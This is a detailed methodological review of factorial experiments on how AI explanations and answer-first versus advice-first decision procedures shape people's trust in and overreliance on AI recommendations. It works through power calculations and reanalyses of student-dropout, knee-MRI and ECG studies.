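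Psychologists tend to read the interaction directly from the logistic coefficients, while an editorial in a leading sociology journal told researchers never to do so. Rohrer and Arslan think the choice of scale should depend on the question being asked. An office that wants to know how many bad decisions it will prevent should use percentage points. A researcher who wants to know how explanations affect an officer's underlying inclination to accept advice might prefer the logistic scale, but that choice assumes inclination turns into decisions the way the logistic model specifies.

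Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised the problem for memory experiments. Psychologists measured the probability of recall but wanted to know about the quality of the stored information. When recall fell faster in one condition than in another, they would conclude that people forgot faster in that condition. Loftus drew four curves that could relate recall probability to information quality. The original interaction remained under two of the curves, disappeared under the third, and reversed under the fourth.

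Crossover interactions don't have this weakness. If an explanation raises overreliance in one procedure and lowers it in the other, it does so on any scale that keeps the results in the same order. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call such interactions "nonremovable" and warn that a single graph can hide them. If the office graphs its results with a line for each procedure, the lines don't cross, because overreliance is lower in the two-step procedure with or without an explanation. If it graphs them with a line for each version of the interface, the lines do cross, because the two-step procedure lowers overreliance from 50% to 25% with an explanation and from 40% to 35% without one.

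To claim a crossover, researchers need good evidence for both of the opposite effects. Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction "borderline" when one factor has an effect at only one level of the other. Such an interaction would survive a change of scale if the effect at the other level were exactly zero, but failing to find an effect doesn't show that it is zero. They classified the 66 significant 2×2 interactions in one year of a psychology journal on ageing, and only four were nonremovable. For 31 of the 66, they had to judge from the graph because the articles had not reported all the necessary tests.

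Questionnaires can also produce a false interaction because their rating scales have a maximum. Suppose people rate their trust from 1 to 5, and an explanation raises the average from 3.0 to 3.8 in the one-step procedure and from 4.6 to 4.9 in the two-step procedure. The second group was already near the top of the scale, so the explanation may have increased trust equally in both groups. Domingue et al. (2022) attribute many problems with interaction studies to this kind of mismatch between the outcome and the statistical model. Rohrer and Arslan recommend models that treat ratings as ordered categories instead of exact quantities. Using such a model removed the false interaction in their simulation.

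### How many people it takes

Let n be the number of people in each cell and σ the standard deviation of their scores, which is how much people in the same cell differ from one another. The mean of a cell then has a variance of σ²/n. The interaction adds and subtracts four cell means, and the variances of independent means add up, so:

standard error of the interaction = √(4σ²/n) = 2σ/√n

The main effect uses the same four means but averages two differences, which halves the result:

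standard error of a main effect = ½ · √(4σ²/n) = σ/√n

The interaction estimate therefore has twice the standard error of a main effect estimated from the same data. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, researchers need four times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect a main effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, they need 16 times as many people, which is Gelman's figure.

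For an 80% chance of a significant result (80% "power"), the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. For an interaction of 0.3σ:

0.3σ = 2.8 × 2σ/√n, so n = (5.6 / 0.3)² ≈ 350

That makes 1,400 people in the four cells together. A main effect of 0.3σ would need about 350 people altogether.

Researchers who plan only for the main effect will usually miss the interaction. Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power for a main effect has 10% power for an interaction half that size. The few studies that detect the interaction will overestimate it, on average by a factor of more than three, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance with so little data.

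Several readers of the 2018 post objected to the assumption that interactions are half the size of main effects. One added that the interaction's standard error is double the main effect's only because of the units used, since dividing the interaction by two makes the standard errors equal. Gelman agrees that an interaction needs 16 times as many people as a main effect only under particular assumptions. If the effects in the two groups are 15 and 25 points, the main effect is 20, the interaction is 10, and the interaction needs 16 times as many people. If the effects are 10 and 30, it needs four times as many, and if they are 0 and 40, it needs no more than the main effect does.

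The power to detect an interaction therefore depends heavily on its expected pattern. Lakens and Caldwell (2021), in *Simulation-Based Power Analysis for Factorial Analysis of Variance Designs*, imagine people rating a cheerful or sad voice assistant that sounds either human or robotic, with 80 people per cell. If cheerfulness raises enjoyment by half a standard deviation for the human voice and has no effect for the robotic one, the power to detect the interaction is 61%. If it instead lowers enjoyment by the same amount for the robotic voice, the interaction is twice as large and the power is 99%. Crossovers like the office's are easier to detect for this reason. If explanations only do somewhat less harm in the two-step procedure, an experiment of ordinary size will probably miss the interaction.

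Some researchers plan with a standardised effect size called f, which makes their assumptions harder to see. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment on academic advising that crossed three kinds of AI involvement with whether the advisor made errors. It had 157 participants, enough for 80% power at f = 0.25, which textbooks call a "medium" effect. In a 2×2 experiment, however, an interaction of f = 0.25 is a full standard deviation. Detecting it with 80% power takes only about 32 people per cell, and an experiment of that size would have about a 14% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.3 standard deviations.

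### Few mistakes to learn from

For overreliance, σ depends on how many wrong recommendations each person sees. An officer who sees only one can score only 0% or 100%, whatever their real inclination. Suppose that average overreliance is 40% and that officers' true rates vary around it with a standard deviation of 20 points. For an officer who sees m wrong recommendations:

σ² = 0.04 + 0.20/m

The first term is the real variation among officers (0.2²), and the second is chance variation from judging each officer on only a few cases.

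| Wrong recommendations per person | σ | People per cell for 80% power to detect a 10-point interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 points | 753 |
| 4 | 30 points | 282 |
| 16 | 23 points | 165 |
| Unlimited | 20 points | 125 |

An AI that is right 80% of the time makes four mistakes in 20 files. To show each officer 16 mistakes, the researchers would need 80 files, and participants might tire and stop reading them carefully. The researchers could make the AI less accurate, but officers who notice will trust it less, and the experiment would test a different kind of system. Underreliance is easier to measure, since the same 20 files contain 16 correct recommendations.

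More participants can't make up for having too few cases where the AI is wrong if everyone sees the same ones. Some wrong predictions come with an explanation that looks absurd and others with one that looks sensible, so the interaction will probably vary from case to case. If it varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, an estimate of the average interaction across such cases based on only four of them has a standard error of at least 20/√4, or 10 points, however many people take part.

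The analysis also has to account for each person making many decisions. An officer who accepts one wrong recommendation is more likely to accept the next, so 16 decisions by one officer contain less information than one decision each by 16 officers. Under the assumptions above, treating all the decisions as independent would make the standard errors nearly 50% too small. When no interaction existed, the analysis would still find a significant one about 29% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

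Researchers can avoid this by giving each person a single score, such as the share of wrong recommendations accepted, and comparing the scores. They can also fit a mixed model, which keeps the individual decisions but adds a term for each person and each case:

log odds of accepting wrong advice = b₀ + b₁·E + b₂·T + b₃·(E × T) + person + case

The person term is that officer's general readiness to accept advice, and the case term is how tempting the wrong recommendation is. A fuller model also lets the explanation's effect and the interaction vary between cases. Because b₃ is in log odds, the earlier questions about scale apply here too, and researchers should convert the results back to percentages before saying how much the explanation matters in each procedure. Planning the sample is also harder because Lakens and Caldwell's software doesn't cover mixed models, so researchers need other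 tools or their own simulations.

### One cell per person or several

In a within-subject experiment, each participant works in several cells. This removes much of the noise, because a trusting officer raises the scores in every cell alike and drops out of the comparison. Lakens and Caldwell give an approximate formula:

people needed within subjects = people needed between subjects × (1 − ρ) / a

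Here a is the number of cells each person works in, and ρ is the correlation between a person's scores in different cells. If an officer sees four wrong recommendations in each cell, the assumptions above give ρ = 0.44. Detecting an interaction of 0.3σ (here 9 points) then takes about 195 people instead of 1,400.

But much of the apparent saving comes from having each officer judge 80 files. If each judged only 20, with five files and one mistake per cell, σ would rise and ρ would fall, and the experiment would need about 775 people.

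The larger worry is carry-over, when experience in one cell changes behaviour in the next. An officer who has spent 20 files writing down a first answer may keep forming one silently after moving to the one-step procedure. An officer who has learned from the explanations that the AI relies mostly on tuition payments will still know this when the explanations are removed. Both kinds make the cells more alike and could hide an interaction. Trust is especially vulnerable to carry-over, and *Asymmetric Trust Effects* used a between-subjects design because people adjust their trust based on the system's performance so far.

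Varying the order of the cells spreads the carry-over among them but doesn't remove it. If explanations teach officers something lasting, the cells without explanations will include some officers who have already learned it. Researchers can check for this by analysing only the first cell each person worked in, though this loses the precision they chose the design for.

As a compromise, a mixed design has each officer use one procedure throughout, both with and without explanations. The interaction compares the within-person effect of explanations between the two procedures, so the design still benefits from ρ, and about 390 people would be enough in the example. Officers can't carry habits from one procedure to the other, but what they learn from explanations can still carry over to cases without them. Spillner and colleagues also crossed the two factors, using the student-support task.

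### Many outcomes and many moderators

A 2×2 experiment on reliance can easily have five outcome measures: agreement, overreliance, underreliance, accuracy and reported trust. If these were independent, testing the interaction for each at the usual 5% level would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. They are related, so the exact figure will differ, but it is well above 5%.

Moderators make this much worse. These are further variables, such as age or experience with AI, that might change the size of an effect. Adding one two-level moderator turns the experiment into a 2×2×2 design with seven effects to test, and Lakens and Caldwell put the chance of at least one false positive at 30% for a single outcome. *Jeremy Freese was ahead of the curve* (2018) quotes the sociologist's 2008 complaint that interactions are much easier to publish than to replicate. Freese partly blamed researchers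 who test dozens of interactions and then present the one that worked as though they had predicted it.

*In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel) suggests asking how likely a significant interaction is to be real, which depends on how plausible it was beforehand and on the power of the test. Suppose one in five of the interactions that researchers test exists. At the 5% significance level, 100 tests with 80% power would produce 16 true positives and 4 false ones, so 80% of the significant results would be real. With 10% power, they would produce 2 true positives and the same 4 false ones, so only a third would be real.

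The usual safeguard is to name one interaction and one outcome before collecting data. Lakens and Caldwell recommend this for researchers who care only about specific tests, and stricter significance thresholds for those who want to explore. Researchers studying explanations and procedure should also predict the interaction's sign, because the mechanisms that might link the two could produce interactions in either direction. Otherwise, they could find a theory for either result afterwards.

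A non-significant interaction needs the same caution. With 70 people per cell and four wrong recommendations each, the standard error of the interaction is about 7 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points on either side of the estimate. Even if the estimate is zero, explanations could raise overreliance by 5 points under one procedure and lower it by 5 under the other.

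## The 2×2 experiment on predicting student dropout

The student-support task comes from an online experiment in which Spillner and colleagues tested all four combinations of procedure and explanation. The 298 people who completed it lived in 29 countries, mostly in Europe and Africa, and were 29 years old on average. They were not experts in student support. Each person worked with only one combination and judged whether 15 students would graduate or drop out.

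The AI was simulated. The team fixed its predictions in advance so that 11 were right and 4 were wrong, making it about as accurate as they expected people to be. They also wrote rules to generate the feature highlights that served as explanations.

Participants got no feedback during the task and learned only at the end how many of their answers had been correct, which limits what they could base their trust on. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for a set answer. Without feedback, a chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38%. People came to rely more on the accurate chatbot only when they saw the correct answer after each conversation.

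Spillner and colleagues measured reported trust with a shortened version of the Human-Computer Trust scale, on which people rate statements about a system from 1 to 5. They left out statements that made little sense after one short session, such as those about personal attachment to the system. They also asked participants whether they had the domain knowledge the task required and had used AI before.

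In the two-step procedure, 67% of first answers were correct. Final accuracy across the whole experiment was 73%, the same as the AI's, so participants would have done just as well by accepting every prediction. Sessions with the two-step procedure took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. Spillner and colleagues also report an average of seven seconds per task, which would account for less than two minutes of the session. Either participants spent most of the session on instructions and questionnaires, or the seven-second figure is a misprint.

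### Reported trust in the four cells

The table shows the average trust rating in each cell, with the standard deviation and the number of people in brackets.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step procedure | 3.25 (0.53; 78) | 3.09 (0.78; 74) | −0.16 |
| Two-step procedure | 3.20 (0.57; 72) | 3.34 (0.61; 74) | +0.14 |
| Effect of asking for a first answer | −0.05 | +0.25 | |

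Explanations lowered trust by 0.16 points in the one-step procedure and raised it by 0.14 points in the two-step procedure. Their average effect is therefore close to zero, and the interaction is 0.14 − (−0.16) = 0.30 points. Spillner and colleagues found a significant interaction, which they call a crossover, but no significant effect of either factor alone.

The published means and standard deviations are enough to check this. The standard error of the interaction is

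√(0.53²/78 + 0.78²/74 + 0.57²/72 + 0.61²/74) ≈ 0.15

The estimate is therefore about two standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.04), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.59. Because the means are rounded to two decimal places, the exact interaction could be between 0.28 and 0.32, and the p-value between about 0.03 and 0.055. The result is borderline before adjustment for covariates.

The evidence for a crossover is weaker still, because a crossover requires two opposite effects, and the explanation's effect in each procedure is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero (the standard errors are 0.11 for one-step and 0.10 for two-step). The best-supported comparison in the table is between procedures among people who saw explanations. Their trust was 0.25 points higher in the two-step procedure, with a standard error of 0.12. Without explanations, the procedure made almost no difference.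 Wagenmakers and colleagues would call this pattern borderline.

The experiment was also too small to reliably detect an interaction of this size. It had 80% power only for an interaction of about 0.41 points, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the true interaction is 0.30 points, an identical experiment would find it significant only 54% of the time. Only estimates of at least 0.29 points would be significant, so a true interaction of 0.15 could reach significance only if the experiment overestimated it by nearly a factor of two.

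Ratings varied much more in the one-step cell with explanations (SD 0.78) than in the other three cells (SD 0.53 to 0.61), and a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Some people in that cell may have found the explanations convincing while others found them off-putting, which an average effect of −0.16 would hide. Because this pattern was noticed after the fact, a new experiment would have to confirm it.

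### The published coefficient

Spillner and colleagues report the interaction on trust as β = −0.50 (p < 0.01), which looks considerably stronger than 0.30 with p ≈ 0.04. They don't state how they coded the two factors, or whether they centred the covariates or standardised the trust scores, so the coefficient can be interpreted in several ways.

The minus sign is harmless, because coding the two-step procedure as 0 and the one-step procedure as 1 would produce it. The size is harder to explain. The regression adjusted for domain knowledge and AI experience, but random assignment should make these similar in all four cells, so adjusting for them should not change 0.30 to 0.50.

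Standardised trust scores would explain the size but not the p-value. The standard deviation of trust was 0.63 points, so half a standard deviation is 0.32 points, close to the raw interaction. But the whole regression explained only 8% of the variation in trust, so the adjustment could hardly reduce the standard error below 0.14. An interaction of 0.32 would then have a p-value of about 0.03.

More likely, −0.50 applies only to some of the participants. The regression had eight terms, which would match explanation, procedure, domain knowledge, AI experience and the four possible interactions among the first three. If the team used that model, −0.50 is the interaction between explanation and procedure for people whose domain knowledge was coded as 0. They could be the low-knowledge group or the high-knowledge group. If the team used the raw ratings from 1 to 5 without centring them, nobody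 could have a rating of 0.

This is an inference from the number of terms, but it fits the coefficient's size and p-value. If it is right, the interaction was about half a point in one part of the sample and smaller than 0.30 in the rest. For the average participant, 0.30 is the better estimate.

The team also chose this regression after seeing that AI experience had no effect and did not interact with anything. Dropping unneeded terms is common, but the published p-value doesn't account for the other models they might have chosen or for testing the same interaction on agreement and overreliance. A simple correction for three outcomes would raise the unadjusted p-value from 0.04 to 0.12.

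### Domain knowledge

People who said they had the necessary domain knowledge reported more trust in the AI (β = 0.24, p = 0.001), but how much more also depended on the procedure (β = −0.22, p < 0.05). People with little knowledge trusted the AI more in the one-step procedure than in the two-step procedure, and the reverse was true for people with adequate knowledge. If the team coded the two-step procedure as 0, as the signs of the coefficients suggest, domain knowledge affected trust almost only in that procedure.

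Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who found the files easy to assess saw the AI confirm their own reasoning, and therefore trusted it more. If so, people whose first answers matched the AI's more often should have reported more trust. The two-step data could test this, but the team doesn't report the correlation.

Domain knowledge was also self-rated and not randomly assigned, so this interaction could be confounded by other differences between participants. Random assignment guards against that for the interaction between explanation and procedure. People who rate their own knowledge highly may just be confident, or inclined to agree with questionnaire statements. Self-rated knowledge had no significant effect on overreliance, so participants with higher ratings were not noticeably better at spotting wrong advice.

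### Overreliance on four wrong predictions

The team analyzed reliance with a mixed model. The two-step procedure increased overreliance (β = 0.46, p = 0.001), multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6. An earlier experiment on cognitive forcing had suggested that the procedure would reduce overreliance. Neither explanations nor their interaction with the procedure had a significant effect on overreliance.

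Spillner and colleagues show the rates of overreliance in a graph but don't give them as numbers. The average can be derived from accuracy and agreement, which differ only in how they count wrong predictions. Accepting one adds to agreement, and rejecting one adds to accuracy. If p is the AI's accuracy and o is overreliance, then:

o = ½ + (agreement − accuracy) / (2(1 − p))

An agreement rate of 73.3%, an accuracy of 73% and four wrong predictions out of 15 give an overreliance of 51%, or between 49% and 52% allowing for rounding. The average participant therefore accepted about two of the four wrong predictions and, by the same derivation, rejected about two of the 11 right ones.

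Around that average, an odds ratio of 1.6 corresponds to overreliance of roughly 44% in the one-step procedure and 56% in the two-step procedure, a difference of about half a prediction per person.

The two-step procedure had a smaller and less certain effect on overall agreement (β = 0.18, p = 0.06), at about 3.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions account for most of it, since a 12-point increase on four of the 15 files comes to about 3 points overall. The procedure therefore seems to have made people accept more wrong advice but not much more correct advice. Spillner and colleagues suggest that other studies may have found better performance with the two-step procedure because it raises agreement with an AI that is more accurate than the user. In their own data, though, the extra agreement probably lowered accuracy by a couple of points.

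This result is fairly solid for the four students whose files were used, but much less so for others. The mixed model allows some wrong predictions to be more tempting than others, but it does not allow the procedure's effect to differ between files. With so few files, such differences could matter a great deal. The reported coefficient and p-value imply a standard error of about 0.14. If the procedure's true effect varied from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.4 (about 10 percentage points), the standard error for wrong predictions in general would be about 0.24, and the result would no longer be significant.

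The first answers in the two-step procedure give a rough idea of how many of these mistakes people would have made without the AI. When the AI contradicted their first answer, participants switched to its answer 35% of the time on average. If their final answers matched the AI's in about 75% of files, their first answers must have matched it in about 62%. Since 67% of first answers were correct, people must have started with the same wrong answer as the AI in about 40% of the files where it was wrong. Seeing the advice raised this to about 56%. The one-step figure of 44% is only slightly higher than the 40% for people who had not yet seen the advice. Each of these estimates could be several points off, because they combine rounded averages.

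Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) report exact counts for a similar case in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In their study, 223 dermatologists assessed 24 sets of skin lesion images, answering before and after they saw the AI's recommendation, which was wrong for five sets. The final answer was wrong in 625 of the 1,115 cases with wrong advice, or 56%. In 543 of those 625, the first answer had already been wrong, so the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 82 cases. The 543 is this high partly because the study counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong. The rate of overreliance can therefore be high even when wrong advice rarely persuades people.

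The experiment found no interaction on overreliance, but this is weak evidence that none exists. The standard error of an interaction is about twice that of the procedure's average effect, so here it would be about 0.28 in log odds, or 7 percentage points. Even an estimate of zero would be compatible with interactions of up to 14 points in either direction.

### Reported trust and reliance

Reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both the agreement rate (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35) and the switch rate (0.09 to 0.39), so it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how often people follow the AI. The agreement and switch rates correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.70. Researchers often expect a correlation of at least 0.70 between two measures of the same thing, though some accept 0.50. Because the correlations with reported trust were well below both thresholds,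 Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct.

Some of the gap is noise, however. A person's agreement rate is based on only 15 yes/no decisions. Someone who accepts 82% of right predictions and 51% of wrong ones would have an agreement rate that varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 points from one set of 15 files to the next. The actual standard deviation between participants was 12.5 points. About three-quarters of the variance between people could therefore be chance, which gives the agreement rate a reliability of only about 0.25. If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, the usual correction gives:

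0.25 / √(0.25 × 0.9) ≈ 0.5

A similar calculation for the switch rate gives about 0.4. Reported trust and reliance would still be different, but much more closely related than the raw correlation suggests. Psychologists studying self-control have the same difficulty. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a pooled analysis in which self-control questionnaires had an average correlation of only 0.10 with behavioural tasks, and notes that researchers have blamed such results on the tasks' low reliability.

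The raw correlation is typical of the field. Among the dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the advice, a correlation of 0.24. Patton and Wickens (2024) also found that the average correlation across people was "quite low" in their review of automation research, *The relationship of trust and dependence*.

Some studies find a stronger relationship. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment in which 42 people used an aid for choosing safe manoeuvres. The correlation between trust and compliance was 0.59 when the aid displayed its confidence and 0.67 when it didn't. With about 21 people in each group, the confidence interval around 0.59 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

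*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between trust and reliance among 208 people who decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. But it also reports negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35, within each of its three explanation groups. These figures could all be right only if the groups differed greatly in both trust and reliance, and the study found no significant difference in either. Either the overall correlation or the group correlations probably have the wrong sign, so the study is weak evidence for any particular value.

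A correlation across people also can't show whether trust and reliance change together. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had 80 people use a two-step procedure to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. The switch rate tended to rise in the first group and fall in the second, while reported trust stayed flat in both.

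In an earlier experiment with a similar design but only one answer per trial, trust had declined in both groups. Holland and colleagues suggest that giving an answer first may change how people see the advice in relation to their own performance. If so, the procedure could affect people's reported trust as well as their behavior.

In the 2×2 experiment, trust and reliance were only weakly correlated (0.25), so the interaction effect on trust has little bearing on reliance. Given this correlation and the spread of the two measures, people who reported one more point of trust agreed with the AI about 5 percentage points more often. Even if trust caused all of that difference, an interaction of 0.30 points would change agreement by only 1.5 percentage points.

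### What could explain the results

Spillner and colleagues think the interaction between explanation and procedure could explain why earlier studies disagree about whether explanations increase trust. Those studies used different procedures, and an explanation that raises trust under one might lower it under the other. That is possible, but effects of about 0.15 points in each direction are too small and uncertain to account for much of the disagreement. The studies also differed in their tasks and types of explanation.

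Of the mechanisms that might link explanations and decision procedure, persuasion best fits the direction of the interaction. Cognitive forcing could also produce that direction if people found the AI's reasons sensible.

The rise in overreliance is harder to explain, because anchoring, commitment, forcing and persuasion all predict less overreliance in the two-step procedure, at least without explanations. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had spent considerable time on their first choice were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. People in the one-step procedure may also have been unusually resistant to the AI's advice. Rader and colleagues found that people who saw advice before forming an opinion looked for faults in it. This would fit the estimate that one-step participants made the AI's mistakes hardly more often than unaided people. Neither account explains why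 the procedure had so little effect on the acceptance of correct advice.

The stakes were imaginary, which may have made participants less engaged. Spillner and colleagues argue that low engagement can't easily explain the rise in overreliance. Careless participants would accept the AI's answer in the one-step procedure and keep their own in the two-step procedure, so overreliance would be lower in the two-step procedure. They could also pick a first answer at random and then adopt the AI's, but first answers were 67% accurate, which suggests that few did so.

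The rule-based explanations are a more serious limitation for studying a joint effect. A real system has systematic weaknesses, and explanations might help users discover them. For example, an officer might notice that the AI gives too much weight to tuition payments and learn to distrust predictions based on them. The simulated AI's mistakes followed no such pattern, so even people who carefully compared its reasons with their own had little to discover. The experiment therefore wasn't a good test of whether answering first helps people use explanations critically.

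Spillner and colleagues advise developers to measure both reported trust and reliance, and to evaluate explanations with the decision procedure people will use. The second recommendation is sensible even if the interaction on trust is a false positive, because the experiment could not rule out a large interaction on overreliance. They also suggest using the two-step procedure during development, to learn where people's intuitions differ from the AI's predictions, and perhaps the one-step procedure in the finished product. A developer who switches procedures this way would have to test the explanations again after the switch.

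## Factorial experiments with medical readers and with adjustable recommendations

In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) crossed explanation and procedure in two experiments. Doctors diagnosed real cases with help from a simulated AI, using either a one-step procedure, called "AI-first", or a two-step procedure, called "human-first". The researchers mainly conclude that AI-first diagnosis is more accurate and that explanations add little or do harm. Each conclusion averages over the other factor, so either could obscure a joint effect.

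### Knee scans

Twelve radiologists from across Italy each read 240 knee MRI scans and judged whether each showed an abnormality. The AI was right about 80% of the time. Every radiologist read 60 scans in each of the four cells. The explanation was a GradCAM heat map.

The table shows accuracy in each cell. The last row is an average weighted by the number of radiologists.

| | No advice | One-step, no explanation | One-step, heat map | Two-step, no explanation | Two-step, heat map |
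|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower expertise (4) | 77% | 81% | 83% | 84% | 73% |
| Higher expertise (8) | 81% | 85% | 86% | 85% | 80% |
| All (12) | 80% | 84% | 85% | 85% | 78% |

Averaged over scans with and without heat maps, the one-step procedure was about 3 points more accurate (p = 0.033). This advantage comes entirely from the scans with heat maps, where it was 7 points more accurate. It was 1 point less accurate on scans without them. For a hospital that doesn't plan to show heat maps, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the one-step, AI-first procedure.

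Heat maps raised accuracy by 1 point in the one-step procedure and lowered it by 7 in the two-step procedure, so the interaction is about −8 points. It was larger for the less expert radiologists (−13 points) than for the others (−6).

Cabitza and colleagues list interactions among their hypotheses but examine them by comparing cells in pairs, which doesn't test the interaction itself. None of the pairwise comparisons in the knee study was significant, which leaves open whether the heat map's effect depends on the procedure. The proper test is simple because all 12 radiologists worked in every cell. It would calculate the heat map's effect in each procedure for each radiologist, subtract one from the other, and check whether the mean of the 12 differences differs from zero. The team put the raw data online, so anyone could run this test.

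If the four cells were independent, the published confidence intervals would give a rough interval for the interaction of about −14 to −2 points. This accounts only for differences between radiologists, but the scans may have differed too. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the data in *Five Degrees of Separation* and refer to the 120 two-step cases as the same set for all respondents. If everyone also saw heat maps on the same scans, those scans may have been harder. If the share of radiologists who get a scan right varies between scans with a standard deviation of 25 points, chance differences between four sets of 60 scans would alone give the interaction a standard error of 6.5 points.

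There is reason to suspect that this happened. In the two-step procedure, advice can alter accuracy only by making people change their answers, and the radiologists changed only about 72 of their 1,440 two-step diagnoses, or one in 20. The 7-point gap between the two-step cells amounts to 50 diagnoses. If the radiologists started out equally accurate in both cells, about 61 of the 72 changes must have been either corrections made without a heat map or new mistakes made with one. That is possible, but harder scans in the heat-map cell seem a more likely explanation. Comparing the first answers in the two cells would settle the question, because the radiologists gave them before seeing any heat map, but the published baseline combines the two cells.

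### Heart tracings

In the second experiment, 25 residents and 19 specialists from the university hospital in Siena diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They used an AI that was right on 14 of them. The team randomly assigned 21 readers to the two-step procedure and 23 to the one-step procedure. Everyone saw the explanations, so this factor varied within readers.

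A cardiologist wrote the explanations, but the readers believed the AI had. *Painting the Black Box White* (2023), a companion paper on the same experiment, includes one for a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. The explanation cites missing P waves (the small bump before each normal heartbeat) and an irregular rhythm.

Eight of the 20 explanations were deliberately wrong or not fully relevant, and four of these were for the six hardest cases. The first five cases all had correct advice and correct explanations, to avoid putting readers off. The AI's six wrong recommendations and the eight flawed explanations were therefore all in the remaining 15 cases, and at least two flawed explanations accompanied correct advice.

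| | No advice | One-step, before explanation | One-step, after explanation | Two-step, before explanation | Two-step, after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 45% | 83% | 82% | 63% | 67% |
| Specialists | 66% | 82% | 82% | 68% | 69% |

Readers were more accurate with the one-step procedure (p < 0.001). Before the explanation appeared, the difference was 20 points for residents and 14 for specialists. In pairwise comparisons, accuracy was higher in both one-step cells than in either two-step cell. Explanations had a small effect that was not significant overall (p = 0.081). When residents and specialists are weighted by their numbers, explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points in the two-step procedure and lowered it by less than 1 point in the one-step procedure. The interaction is therefore about +3 points, the opposite sign from the knee study, but the team again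 did not test it. A suitable test would calculate each reader's change after the explanations and compare the average change between the one-step and two-step groups.

Even a significant result would be hard to interpret, because readers always saw the explanation after giving a diagnosis. One-step readers saw the ECG with the AI's diagnosis, gave their own, then saw the explanation and could revise. Two-step readers diagnosed the ECG on their own, then again after the AI's advice, and again after the explanation. In both groups, the explanation came with an extra chance to reconsider, so the residents' 4-point gain could come from the cardiologist's reasons or from another look at the ECG. Separating the two effects would require giving some readers the extra chance without an explanation.

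This sequence also leaves out showing the case, the advice and the explanation on one screen, which is the combination a designer would be most likely to build. Readers had already made a diagnosis when the explanation appeared, so the experiment could not detect anchoring that might make explanations harmful in a true one-step procedure.

### Why AI-first might have won

Cabitza and colleagues had expected the opposite, since earlier studies with lay participants suggested that seeing advice first would bias people. They offer two explanations. Doctors who have recorded a diagnosis may defend it when the AI disagrees and become complacent when it agrees. Alternatively, the AI's suggestion may replace the doctor's own gut reaction, so that the doctor can examine the suggestion more critically. They add that doctors in both specialties, unlike the lay participants, have long worked with computer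 aids.

The specialists' results are consistent with the idea of commitment. Their accuracy rose only from 66% to 68% when they saw the advice after answering, whereas specialists who saw it at the start reached 82%. Residents revised their answers much more, but their final accuracy was still 20 percentage points below that of residents in the one-step group.

The one-step results are almost too good, though. The AI was right in 70% of cases, so readers who accepted all of its correct advice would still have needed to correct 40% of its mistakes to reach 82%. How often could they have done that alone? According to the re-analysis by Cabitza and colleagues, unaided readers were right in 54% of cases and gave the AI's diagnosis in 61%. Let r be the share of all cases where the reader was right and the AI wrong. Both were right in 0.54 − r, so they made the same mistake in 0.61 − (0.54 − r)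 = 0.07 + r. These two kinds of case must fit within the 30% where the AI was wrong:

r + (0.07 + r) ≤ 0.30, so r ≤ 0.115

Unaided readers were therefore right on at most 38% of the AI's mistakes. To reach 82%, the one-step group must have either accepted essentially all the correct advice without being misled by any of the wrong advice, or become better at reading ECGs after seeing a suggestion. The team proposes something close to the second explanation. The one-step group may also have contained better readers, but nobody can check this because that group gave no unaided diagnoses. With random assignment, chance differences between the groups could plausibly explain a few points of the gap, but not 14 to 20.

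Despite these results, the team recommends the two-step procedure when a hospital first introduces an AI and at regular intervals afterwards. Doctors' unaided first answers let the hospital check whether they are losing their skills and whether the AI's advice improves their diagnoses.

### The white-box paradox

Developers add explanations to make "black box" AI systems easier to understand. Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for cases where explanations leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it. They suggest that explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is right.

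Their evidence for this comes from how two-step readers revised their answers. In the knee study, radiologists who saw a heat map were less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong, and less likely to correct a wrong answer that the AI shared. In the ECG study, explanations made readers more likely to adopt the AI's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong, and flaws in the explanations did little to prevent this. Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022), in *Painting the black box white*, an earlier version of the companion paper, found that readers rated flawed explanations only slightly lower than correct ones and changed fewer diagnoses after seeing them, but with 44 readers neither difference was significant.

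Persuasion of this kind doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. When a reader and an AI are equally accurate on a yes/no question, each is right in half of their disagreements, so adopting the AI's answer more often doesn't change accuracy on average. The radiologists were about as accurate as the AI. In the ECG study, the AI was more accurate than the unaided readers, so extra persuasion should have helped them a little, as it apparently did in the two-step group. Persuasion can therefore explain the ECG result, but it can explain the 7-point loss on the knee scans only if the heat maps were especially convincing when the AI was wrong.

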